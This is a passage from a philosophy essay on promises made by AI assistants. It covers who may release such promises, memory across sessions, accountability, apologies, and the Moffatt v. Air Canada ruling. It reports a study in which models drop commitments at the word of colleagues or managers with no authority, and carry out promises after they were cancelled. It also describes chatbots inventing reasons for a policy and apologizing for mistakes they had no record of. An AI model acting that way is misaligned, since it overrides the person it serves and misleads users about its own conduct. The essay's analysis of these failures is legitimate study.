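Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, derives the power of release from the authority that a promise gives the promisee. Suppose I promise you a lift home, then notice that you are out of shape and would benefit from the walk. You still decide, and you can insist on the lift for a good reason or a bad one. You would not have much authority if you had to insist, so you can also release me from the promise. Similarly, Thursday's assistant could not use its judgment that Mara would learn more by finding the error herself as a reason to keep quiet.

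According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall thinks people already have some authority to make demands of one another before anyone promises anything. They can demand that nobody force, manipulate or deceive them into accepting a promise. The same protection should apply when someone gives up a promise made to them. Suppose the budget total was still wrong and the assistant, with the file in view, wrote, "I'll skip the budget, since that's sorted, yes?" Mara's "yes" would not be much of a release.

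Other people may be counting on a promise without having the power to cancel it. Molina (2020), in *Promises, Rights, and Deontic Control*, imagines a restaurant owner, Guido, who promises his waiter Aldo a raise in two months. The law requires equal pay for equal work, so another waiter, Octavio, expects a raise too, and Guido knows it. Aldo can end the promise by saying he no longer needs the money, but if Octavio says the same, Guido still owes Aldo the raise. Molina thinks Octavio might have grounds for complaint if Guido broke his word, but that doesn't let Octavio release him. Mara's co-applicant is in Octavio's position. He may be relying on the assistant to catch the error, but he can't release it from its promise to do so.

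### Endings that need nobody's consent

Some promises end without anyone releasing the assistant from them. Monday's promise applied only if Mara came back to the application, so if the funder withdraws the grant and she never does, the assistant never has to act on it. A promised act can also become impossible, as when an assistant has promised to correct a spreadsheet that someone else then deletes, or unnecessary, as when Mara has already corrected the total.

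These endings depend on facts, so anyone can report them, but the assistant should check the report. If a colleague says Mara has fixed the total, the assistant can add up the lines in her file. If he says she no longer wants to hear about it, he is reporting that she has released the assistant from its promise, and only Mara can confirm that.

If an assistant makes its own promise impossible to keep, as it would by opening with the summary, it has broken the promise and has not been released from it. *Empty Commitments* describes promises that an assistant could never have kept. No one releases the assistant from these either, and the user may still be waiting for the promised reminder.

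### Testing whose word counts

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models can tell who is entitled to cancel. They call this entitlement standing, and for a commitment c they define the set of people who have it as

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}.

Here y is the promisee, and π is the policy of the operator, the organization that runs the assistant. Standing to cancel is specific to a person and a commitment. If Mara asked a colleague to decide about the budget while she was away, he could cancel the assistant's promise about the budget but not one about her letters of support.

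The researchers scripted chats in which a workplace team shares an assistant. In one, Alice asks it to book a meeting room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees in a reply the researchers wrote. Other people chat and ask it small questions, and then someone tries to cancel the booking. Later, an automatic message announces that the agenda is final, and the assistant has to decide whether to book the room.

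The cancellation came from Alice, from a colleague she had named to decide, from another colleague, from her manager, or from a bot. A direct cancellation or a hint ("looks like we won't need a room after all") counted if the speaker had the authority to cancel. If someone reported that Alice had cancelled, the assistant was supposed to ask her, and if someone claimed that the room was closed, it was supposed to check. In one variation, Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, but the cancellation should still have stood.

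Adding a control in which nobody cancelled brought the total to 15 situations. The researchers combined these with eight kinds of task, three wordings, a short or long wait, and the presence or absence of a written policy, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They used a quarter of the episodes for tuning and reported results on the other 1,080. Under the policy, only the requester or someone they had named could cancel a request. If anyone else tried, including a manager the requester had not named, the assistant had to check with the requester.

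The study separates two errors. In an unauthorized release, the assistant drops a promise on the word of someone who has no authority to cancel it. In an override, it carries out a promise that someone with that authority has cancelled. A test has to measure both, because an assistant could avoid all errors of one kind by always keeping its promises or always dropping them. It also has to measure how often a model forgets a promise. The table gives percentages of runs, first without the written policy and then with it.

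| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

The two smaller models at the top mostly failed by carrying out promises that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B went ahead in 69% of runs without the policy, even after the promisee herself had cancelled directly. In one transcript it replies, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but loses track of the cancellation and books the room a few turns later, when the agenda is final.

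Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the promise but let people other than the promisee cancel it. Without the policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs respectively when another colleague directly told them to, and in 97% and 100% when the manager did. The table's figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is much lower because it also covers hints and notices from bots, and in those cases the model usually asked the promisee. When GPT-6.1 Sol heard second-hand that the promisee had cancelled, it checked with her in 89% of runs if the report came from a colleague and in none if it came from her manager.

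The runs in which nobody cancelled show how much of this is forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of those promises, GPT-6 Luna 36% and Qwen3.8-27B 31%. Some of these failures came from one badly designed task, in which the promisee asked for an announcement without supplying its text. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% came from this task, because it sensibly asked for the text, never got it and never posted. Without that task, Llama still dropped 57% and Qwen3.8-27B 20%. Llama's 61% for unauthorized release is therefore misleading, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had said anything. Qwen3.8-27B's rate for unauthorized release is still 33 points above its rate of forgetting.

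Most of the models also let a bystander revive a cancelled promise. Without the policy, five of the six models acted on a colleague's "go ahead" in 67% to 100% of runs, often immediately, without waiting for the condition. GPT-6.1 Sol acted on it in 8%.

### What the models were missing

The written policy helped the models that already kept track of promises. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy across the situations rose from 50% to 81% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 35% to 63%, mostly because both models now asked the promisee. The smaller models kept overriding promises, and GPT-6 Luna did so more than twice as often as before.

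To find out why, Wei and colleagues left out the policy and supplied the missing information one piece at a time. Adding a sentence stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it cut unauthorized release from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but had little effect on overrides. They then added a running note of the open promise and whom the assistant owed it to. Unauthorized release fell further, to 10% for Qwen and 0% for Sol. But overrides became more common in three models, rising from 53% to 74% in Gemma, because the note still listed the commitment as open and owed to Alice after she had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the release, overrides fell to 32% in Gemma and from 37% to 3% in GPT-6 Luna, but did not fall in Llama.

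Letting a model reason before answering had a similarly mixed effect. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but without the policy it became much more likely to drop a promise at the request of someone who had no authority to cancel it. Better tracking of who said what does not give a model a rule for who can cancel a promise.

The researchers wrote those notes themselves, knowing what happened in each script. An assistant in use would have to keep its own notes, so they gave five of the models a commitment ledger. One tool recorded a promise and the person the assistant owed it to. Another marked the promise open, released, done or on hold, and recorded who had caused the change. The software showed the model its ledger after every message.

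Even without the policy, overrides nearly vanished in four of the five models, falling from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, from 21% to 0% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 4% to 0% for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama, the fifth model, recorded releases accurately but often did not follow its own records. The ledger probably helped because a model could process the cancellation when it arrived and read the result later, instead of having to find the remark again among other messages.

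The ledger also preserved mistakes. Without the policy, the models recorded a cancellation by someone with no authority to cancel as a valid release in 42% to 85% of runs, and Gemma's unauthorized releases, after subtracting forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. With the policy, false entries fell to 1% or less for Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna, but Llama still made them in 68% of runs. All five models were more accurate with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, but only GPT-6 Luna's gain, from 49% to 83%, was clearly larger than chance variation.

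The researchers scripted every chat in English, and only the promisee answered the assistant's questions. Most figures come from a single run of each episode. The biggest limitation for Mara's case is that the study does not test separate conversations. Each episode is one continuous channel of 10 or 29 steps, and both the promise and the cancellation stay in the conversation.

The problem could easily be worse when an assistant carries promises from one conversation to the next. Like the note that made overrides more common, the entry "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first" records the promise and who it was made to, but not what has happened since. If Mara writes "Don't bother with the budget" in another chat on Wednesday and the software doesn't update the entry, the assistant will still find an open promise on Thursday. Wei and colleagues cite research by Cerruti, Okamoto and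 Erol that found a similar fault with permissions: an agent's memory can lose the fact that someone withdrew a permission, so the permission stays in force.

### When Mara removes the record

Now suppose that Mara deletes the entry on Wednesday. She has the standing to cancel the promise, so the question is whether deleting the entry amounts to saying "never mind". Tearing up an IOU in front of the debtor usually releases him, because it is meant to tell him that he no longer has to pay, but burning a letter in which a friend promised to visit does not release the friend.

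If Mara opens her memory settings, reads that one line and deletes it, knowing that the assistant depends on it, she probably means to cancel the promise. But if she cleared the whole list, or just wanted to keep her finances out of a company's files, she may not. Owens argues that nobody can promise by accident, because giving another person authority over what you do takes a deliberate choice. Releasing someone from a promise gives that authority back, so by the same reasoning it should take a deliberate choice too.

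Either way, the assistant probably won't mention the budget on Thursday, and Mara can hardly complain, since she deleted the entry that would have reminded it. Whether she released the assistant from its promise matters if the promise turns up again, for example when a search of her past chats finds Monday's transcript. If she did, the assistant is no longer bound by it, though it might still mention a wrong total to be helpful. If she was only tidying up, the promise still stands. Marking the entry "released by Mara" would settle this, but it would also keep text she may have wanted gone. Perhaps when she deletes such an entry, the software should ask whether she also wants to cancel the promise, and delete the other copies if she does.

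Thursday's request for a shorter summary doesn't release the assistant from its promise, which was meant for exactly that case. "Just the summary today, I have no time for anything more" is closer to a release, like the hint about the meeting room. It probably is one if Mara remembers Monday's conversation, but if she has forgotten it, she can't have meant to cancel the promise. The assistant can find out by writing, "On Monday I said I'd raise the error in your budget total first. Shall we leave it for now?" Asking has almost no downside here, because the question itself raises the error.

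Switching memory off is less specific than either of these. It doesn't release the assistant from its promise, but Mara can't blame the assistant for failing to keep it while memory is off, just as someone who moves without leaving an address can't blame a friend for not writing. If she turns memory on again before Thursday and the entry is still there, the assistant should treat the promise as open. If she had written "Forget everything you've promised me", she would have released the assistant from all its promises, and changing a setting would not bring them back.

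### When somebody else removes it

An administrator at Mara's workplace might turn off memory for everyone, which would delete her entry. Controlling the storage doesn't by itself give him the authority to cancel the promise. Under the formula, he could release the assistant only if the operator's policy allowed it.

Some policies that let someone other than the recipient cancel an assistant's promise are reasonable. An employer might let the facilities manager cancel any room booking, including one the assistant has promised to make. A policy that let the company behind the assistant cancel any of its promises would be much harder to defend. If the company is the one making the promise, as a shop is when its staff promise a refund, it would be releasing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Hobbes on the same weakness in promises to oneself: "he that can bind, can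 release."

Replacing the model on Wednesday doesn't release anyone from the promise either, because nobody with the standing to cancel it has done so. If the promise belonged to the old model alone, it might lapse, as a painter's promise of a portrait lapses when he dies. If it belongs to the service, or if the new model takes over the old one's commitments, it remains in force, and Mara can cancel it on Thursday just as she could have on Monday. The new model might be worse at noticing the entry, which would make a broken promise more likely but wouldn't cancel the promise.

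### Promises to refuse

On Monday, Mara drafts an angry email to her co-applicant and decides not to send it. She tells the assistant, "Don't let me send that message, even if I ask," and it replies, "I won't." On Thursday she writes, "Send it." If the person who receives a promise can always cancel it, her message seems to cancel this one, and the promise fails in the situation she wanted it for.

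Owens discusses a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever the smoker says later. Owens isn't sure this can be a valid promise. The law generally won't enforce it, and he thinks most tobacconists who gave in would find it hard to say whether they had wronged the smoker. He tries to explain this confusion with his theory that promises serve people's interest in deciding matters for themselves. Here it is unclear whether the tobacconist should respect the man who gave up smoking or the man who has started again.

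In *Promises without release*, Pruss (2015) is more willing to accept a promise that the promisee cannot cancel. In his example, a boss promises to fire an employee if he is inexcusably late for another meeting with senior management, and he is. The promise would have been pointless if he could now release her from it, so either it was never a promise or some promises do not allow release. Pruss explores the second possibility, though one could reply that the boss was only giving a warning. He contrasts her promise with a promise to fire the employee if it rains during a full moon, which he thinks would not normally bind, since the employee gains nothing from it. Mara does gain something from a promise not to send her email, so on a view like Pruss's, it might be binding. Molina also leaves room for exceptions, claiming only that granting the power of release is one of the main functions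 of promising.

An assistant has practical reasons to let Mara cancel the promise. The email is hers, and the assistant can't reliably tell whether she has thought it over and changed her mind or is just angry again, as she was on Monday. She can also copy the text and send it herself, so the assistant can't stop her the way the only tobacconist in town could stop a smoker.

The promise can be useful even if Mara can always cancel it. It stops anyone else with access to the chat from having the email sent. Normally "Send it" would be enough to release the assistant, but Mara said in advance that a bare request should not count, so the assistant can require her to cancel the promise explicitly. It could answer, "On Monday you asked me not to send this even if you told me to. Do you want to cancel that?" She then has Monday's decision in mind when she decides on Thursday, which she might not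 have otherwise. If she says yes, the assistant should stop refusing.

A delay would protect Mara better. Suppose the assistant had promised to wait 24 hours after she cancelled before sending the email. She could still release it from its promise, but a mood that passed overnight would not lead to the email being sent. If she still wanted to send it on Friday, her wish would look less like the pianist's passing desire for a second glass of wine in Bratman's example.

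If the delay is only part of the promise, Mara can immediately release the assistant from the delay too, so something other than the promise has to enforce it. Ordinary code could mark the cancellation "on hold" in a ledger and withhold it from the assistant for a day. Mara would have chosen this restriction herself, and it would work whether or not an assistant can make promises. Wei and colleagues did not test anything like it.

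A lock would also stop Mara when she has a good reason to open it. On Thursday, for example, the co-applicant might ask for her objections in writing by five o'clock. The delay should therefore be short and cover only the one email. Mara could still get around it by deleting the memory entry, since the assistant would then have no record that it was supposed to refuse. To prevent that, the software would have to lock the entry too, so for a day Mara could not delete something it had stored about her.

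## Who answers for a broken promise

On Thursday, the assistant shortens Mara's summary and never mentions the budget. She submits the application that afternoon. A month later the funder rejects it because the budget lines add up to more than the stated total. Mara opens a new conversation and writes, "You said you'd raise the budget error before anything else."

If a colleague had made that promise, she would be right to complain to him. He could tell her how he came to forget and try to repair the damage, perhaps by calling the funder. He would lose something as a result of her complaint, if only her good opinion, and she would expect him to act differently next time.

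One person usually bears all these parts of accountability, but different people or organizations can bear different parts. A hospital can compensate a patient for a mistake made by a surgeon who has since died, and an investigator can explain a train crash that he had nothing to do with. In Mara's case, the assistant and the company that runs it share the parts. Cross-session memory helps the assistant much more with some of them than with others.

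### Explaining the failure

An assistant without memory has only Mara's word that there was a promise. If it has memory, the software may give it the entry "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first", and perhaps Thursday's transcript, in which nobody raised the error. The assistant can then confirm her account.

It usually can't say why it failed, because the conversation looks the same whether the software missed the entry or the model ignored it.

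Assistants still tend to offer reasons. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model why it could not link to its sources. It answered that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, the chatbot withdrew them and said it had no insight into the reasons for the policy.

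The company's engineers have the logs and can rerun Thursday's conversation, so the company is better able to explain the failure than the assistant. Some philosophers think the company is also the right target for the complaint.

### The company's word

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, arguing that a machine cannot vouch for its own reliability. He was writing about systems such as route planners, which produce sentences that no engineer wrote, and he divides the authorship of those sentences. The machine supplies the content and form, while responsibility for the act performed with the sentence, such as promising or asserting, can go to the person or company that deployed the machine.

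His example is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. As his proxy, Lisa chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but if someone asks why they bought whole wheat, Bart has to answer. If the assistant is the company's proxy in this sense, the company made the promise to Mara and broke it.

Nickel thinks people may have to assign responsibility, by law or convention, to avoid cases where nobody is responsible. He imagines a company that sells airline tickets through a dialogue system. One day a price rise is missed and tickets sell at the wrong prices. The company then disowns those sales because the prices didn't reflect its intentions.

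Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, use a tax collector to explain when a proxy's words count as the principal's. If a state taxes income at 6% and someone earns $50,000, the state is already committed to demanding $3,000, and the collector's letter turns that commitment into a demand. The collector can make this demand on the state's behalf as long as he stays within the state's commitments. Green and Michel argue that a sufficiently sophisticated machine, such as a police robot that decides whether to fine or warn a speeding driver, could speak for its department in the same way.

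An assistant that correctly quotes its company's refund policy would be much like the tax collector. Monday's sentence is harder to fit, because the company had no commitment to raise Mara's budget error for the assistant to state. At most, the company had told customers that its assistant remembers earlier conversations. If the tax collector, touched by a taxpayer's story, had promised to come back on Friday and help with her forms, most people would say the promise was his own. If the assistant cannot make promises of its own, nobody seems to have made the one to Mara.

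When a speech act has moral requirements built into it, Green and Michel suggest that people can trace the moral evaluation back to the machine's designers or include the machine itself among the agents they assess morally. They think the two approaches are compatible.

### Löhr's dilemma

The philosopher Guido Löhr thinks that proxies cannot fill the gap. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a fitting target. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with cases such as an elevator that learns from traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned to do. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that promises by chatbots produce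 a gap of a different kind:

1. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person.
2. People have no way to describe what advanced chatbots do except with words such as "promise" and "request", which normally imply obligations of this kind.
3. In many cases the company does not have the obligation, even though it is responsible for the product.
4. The chatbot does not seem capable of having it.
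5. So either chatbots don't really speak, and people have no words for what they do, or the notion of responsibility has to widen to include chatbots.

Löhr prefers to widen the notion. Most of his evidence supports the third step and comes from an imaginary device, Alexa 2.0, which takes a year to adapt to its owner. If you order chocolate through it and socks arrive, Amazon owes you an apology, and the proxy view gets this right. But if you tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food, Löhr thinks complaining to Amazon would be futile, because its technicians would find a working device that still has things to learn. The same would happen if Alexa promised to buy you a new product on its release and then didn't. Amazon could not even tell you why. If such failures went on for months, Amazon would be liable for selling a defective device, but it still wouldn't be the one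 that broke its word about the oven.

Critics of responsibility gaps reply that some events, such as the elevator's behavior, are accidents that nobody has to be blamed for. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because if we say that Alexa promised something, we are already saying that someone has an obligation, and it makes no sense to add that nobody does.

His third step is less convincing for Mara's assistant than for Alexa 2.0. The imaginary device changes its own network in its owner's home, beyond Amazon's control. Mara's assistant carries over information about her as stored text, and the company's software determines what to store and when to supply it. The company can also estimate how often this will fail by running tests like those in *Empty Commitments*. Cross-session memory therefore gives the company much of the control and foresight that the elevator's manufacturer lacked.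 When a promise fails because a memory entry went missing, it is much more fitting to hold the company responsible than it would be if the device had learned the wrong thing.

A company can also have an obligation to one particular person. Amazon owes the chocolate only to the customer who ordered it. Löhr's cases do show that an obligation to supply a working product differs from an obligation to keep each promise. Suppose the assistant raised promised matters 99 times out of 100, as advertised, and Mara's was the one it missed. The company might then have supplied the product it advertised, but she would still have lost her grant because she relied on the assistant's word. A company could agree to take responsibility for every promise its assistant makes, as shops do for their staff, but it would then have a strong reason to stop the assistant from making so many.

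The choice in the last step also leaves out some options. Williams and Bayne describe chatbots as speakers of a partial kind, and Mallory thinks that users make believe that chatbots speak. Whatever their faults, both views give us ways to describe what chatbots do. If people extended responsibility to the assistant, they would have to say what Mara could then do to it.

### Whether a complaint costs the assistant anything

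She could complain, and the assistant could remember the complaint. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if those it deals with can impose sanctions on it, because asserting is a social practice governed by norms. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they say this requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. They concluded that two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, did not meet the last condition. Users can give such systems poor ratings, but the systems have no interests, so nothing is good or bad for them.

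Their subject is assertion, but the requirement seems at least as reasonable for promising, since someone who makes a promise stakes their credibility on it. Mara meets the condition about keeping track without help, because she won't soon forget the broken promise. Memory helps the assistant meet the condition about sensitivity. If the assistant writes "Mara complained that I did not raise the budget error as promised", that line can be included in later conversations, and a model that processes it may check for open promises before starting on anything else.

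The entry does nothing to meet the last condition. A customer-service ticket also records a complaint, passes it to whoever deals with the customer next, and may change how they treat her. The ticket can punish a clerk if his manager counts complaints when deciding his bonus, but nobody thinks it punishes the ticketing software. A complaint in the assistant's memory likewise punishes no one, because no clerk is involved.

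Even if the assistant has learned to pursue its users' trust, losing Mara's trust doesn't necessarily leave it worse off. A chess program pursues checkmate, and few people think that losing a game leaves it worse off. Nor does a stored complaint count as a sanction just because it changes the assistant's behavior, since resetting a thermostat changes its behavior too and isn't a sanction. If some future system turned out to have interests of its own, Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion would no longer hold for it, but this would depend on what the system was like and not on whether it had a memory.

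In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* in February 2026, MIT professor Deb Roy asks what it means to have speech without a speaker. He argues that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say" (quoted in MIT News). He finds no such agent in a language model.

Memory lets Mara's complaint affect her later conversations with the assistant, but the complaint stays in her account, so the assistant still has a clean record with every other user. If a colleague had let her down, half the department might have heard. Mara can also delete the complaint, and the company can delete it along with everyone else's, whereas people can't clear their own reputations by editing a file. The remaining penalties fall mostly on Mara. The assistant loses nothing if she stops trusting it with reminders,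 but she goes without part of a service she pays for.

If she rates Thursday's reply as bad, and the company trains on ratings, some later model may keep its promises more often. That would be an improvement, but in a model that never dealt with her. The company does have a future, and she can make it worse by canceling her subscription, warning her colleagues or suing.

This also affects how much Mara should have believed the assistant on Monday. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, this has overlooked consequences for when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. Mara has reason to believe a colleague who says "I'll do it" partly because he will have to face her afterward. Her reason to believe the assistant has to come from its record of following through, or from a company that will answer for it.

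### Apologies and amends

Magnus and colleagues report that in October 2024 someone opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given them the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that the user's trust was important to it, and that it wanted to help make things right, then asked what the topic had been. Nothing in the reply suggests that Copilot had any record of the earlier answer, so it seems to have apologized without knowing whether it had made the mistake.

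Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like the recorded apology for a delay that callers hear while on hold. At the other extreme is the categorical apology, an ideal for which the philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features. For instance, the person who apologizes gets the facts right, is actually responsible for the wrong, commits to reform and redress, and feels emotions such as guilt. Many real apologies fall short of this ideal, so Magnus and colleagues accept that falling short of it doesn't prove that chatbots can't apologize at all. They give further arguments for that claim.

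An apology is an act rather than a report, and it requires first-person attitudes, which a chatbot may lack. When someone tells you "I am angry," you conclude that they are angry, not that you are. A chatbot learns to say "I" from training text full of other people's first-person sentences, and Magnus and colleagues doubt that a system can get first-person beliefs by echoing them.

Accepting an apology means treating the other party as morally accountable and able to make credible commitments about how it will behave. Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots can make plans or build long-term relationships, and they point out that many begin each conversation with no record of the last. Chatbots also apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

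They also reject the idea that users could make believe that a chatbot is apologizing, as Mallory thinks users make believe that it is stating facts. Someone who tells a friend to look just above Orion's belt uses a fiction about a hunter to point at real stars. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things can be useful in that way, because its sentences may be true of the world. Pretending that it is sorry is more like a child pretending that the couch is a fire truck, because the pretense is only about the pretend character.

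Memory weakens some of this. With Monday's entry and Thursday's transcript in its context, the assistant could check Mara's complaint before apologizing, and could tell a user who had invented a promise that it found no record of one. Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apology could become informative if the chatbot didn't apologize when it had made no mistake, or apologized more seriously for worse mistakes. An apology could also be informative about the future. If the assistant apologizes to Mara and saves an entry reminding it to look for open promises at the start of later conversations, the apology is evidence that it will handle the next promise better, even for someone who is only pretending that the assistant is sorry.

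Magnus and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that even if a chatbot did better after apologizing, this would not show a change of heart or a decision that the apology had expressed. They are probably right about the change of heart, but their claim about the decision is weaker, because an entry written along with the apology could cause the later improvement, much as a person's resolution would. They are also more confident than the evidence allows that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, as their disagreement with Williams and Bayne shows. Green and Michel reach a similar conclusion about apologies from a different starting point. They grant that machines could have beliefs and objectives, but argue that a sincere apology requires feeling regret, so a machine without experiences could only apologize insincerely.

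Mara may care more about the grant than about anyone's regret. The assistant can correct the total, draft an appeal to the funder and look up the next deadline. This work is useful, but the assistant would do the same for anyone who asked, and it gives up nothing to do it. A colleague who spent his Saturday on the appeal would be making amends partly by giving up his own time. Only the company can offer compensation. In a study of robot mistakes that Magnus and colleagues cite, people who took a practical view of the service responded better to compensation than to an apology.

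They advise designers to make clear who is responsible when a chatbot fails. In Mara's case the assistant might write, "My notes show that I said I would raise the error on Thursday, and I didn't. I've corrected the total. If you want to make a complaint, this is where to send it." This message expresses no regret, and she would probably find it more useful than Copilot's reply.

### What a tribunal decided about an airline's chatbot

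Eleven years after Nickel imagined an airline ticket seller disowning its software, Air Canada tried something similar. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page on the site, which said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

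In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money by doing so. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

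The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline had carelessly given a customer false information about its own policy. It did not find that the chatbot had promised anything, or that a contract obliged Air Canada to grant the fare, although the case is often cited as showing that companies must keep their chatbots' promises. The result agrees with Nickel's view that the company should answer, but the reasoning does not depend on his notion of a proxy or on any view about whether chatbots speak. A misprinted leaflet could have led to the same order. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

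California has since addressed the airline's argument in a law known as AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to establish a legal wrong, and the defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

Mara's claim would be harder to win than Moffatt's. He relied on a statement about an existing policy, which was false when the chatbot made it. "I'll raise the budget error before anything else" is a statement about future conduct, which is not a misrepresentation just because the conduct never happens. Her best argument would be that the sentence implied the assistant already had a way to do what it said. If memory was off on Monday, that was false, and the company could have known that its assistant made such statements.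 If memory was on and the search missed the entry, she would have to show that the company was careless in building or describing the feature.

She would also have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the assistant, even though it had told her about the error on Monday and the company may have warned her to check its work. Her loss is also hard to measure, because nobody knows whether she would have won the grant with the right total. Moffatt's loss was simply the difference between two fares.

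Whatever her chances, Mara would need to prove what the assistant told her. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The memory entry of the promise would help her, but it is a summary that leaves out the exact words, so the best evidence is Monday's conversation, if she hasn't deleted it.
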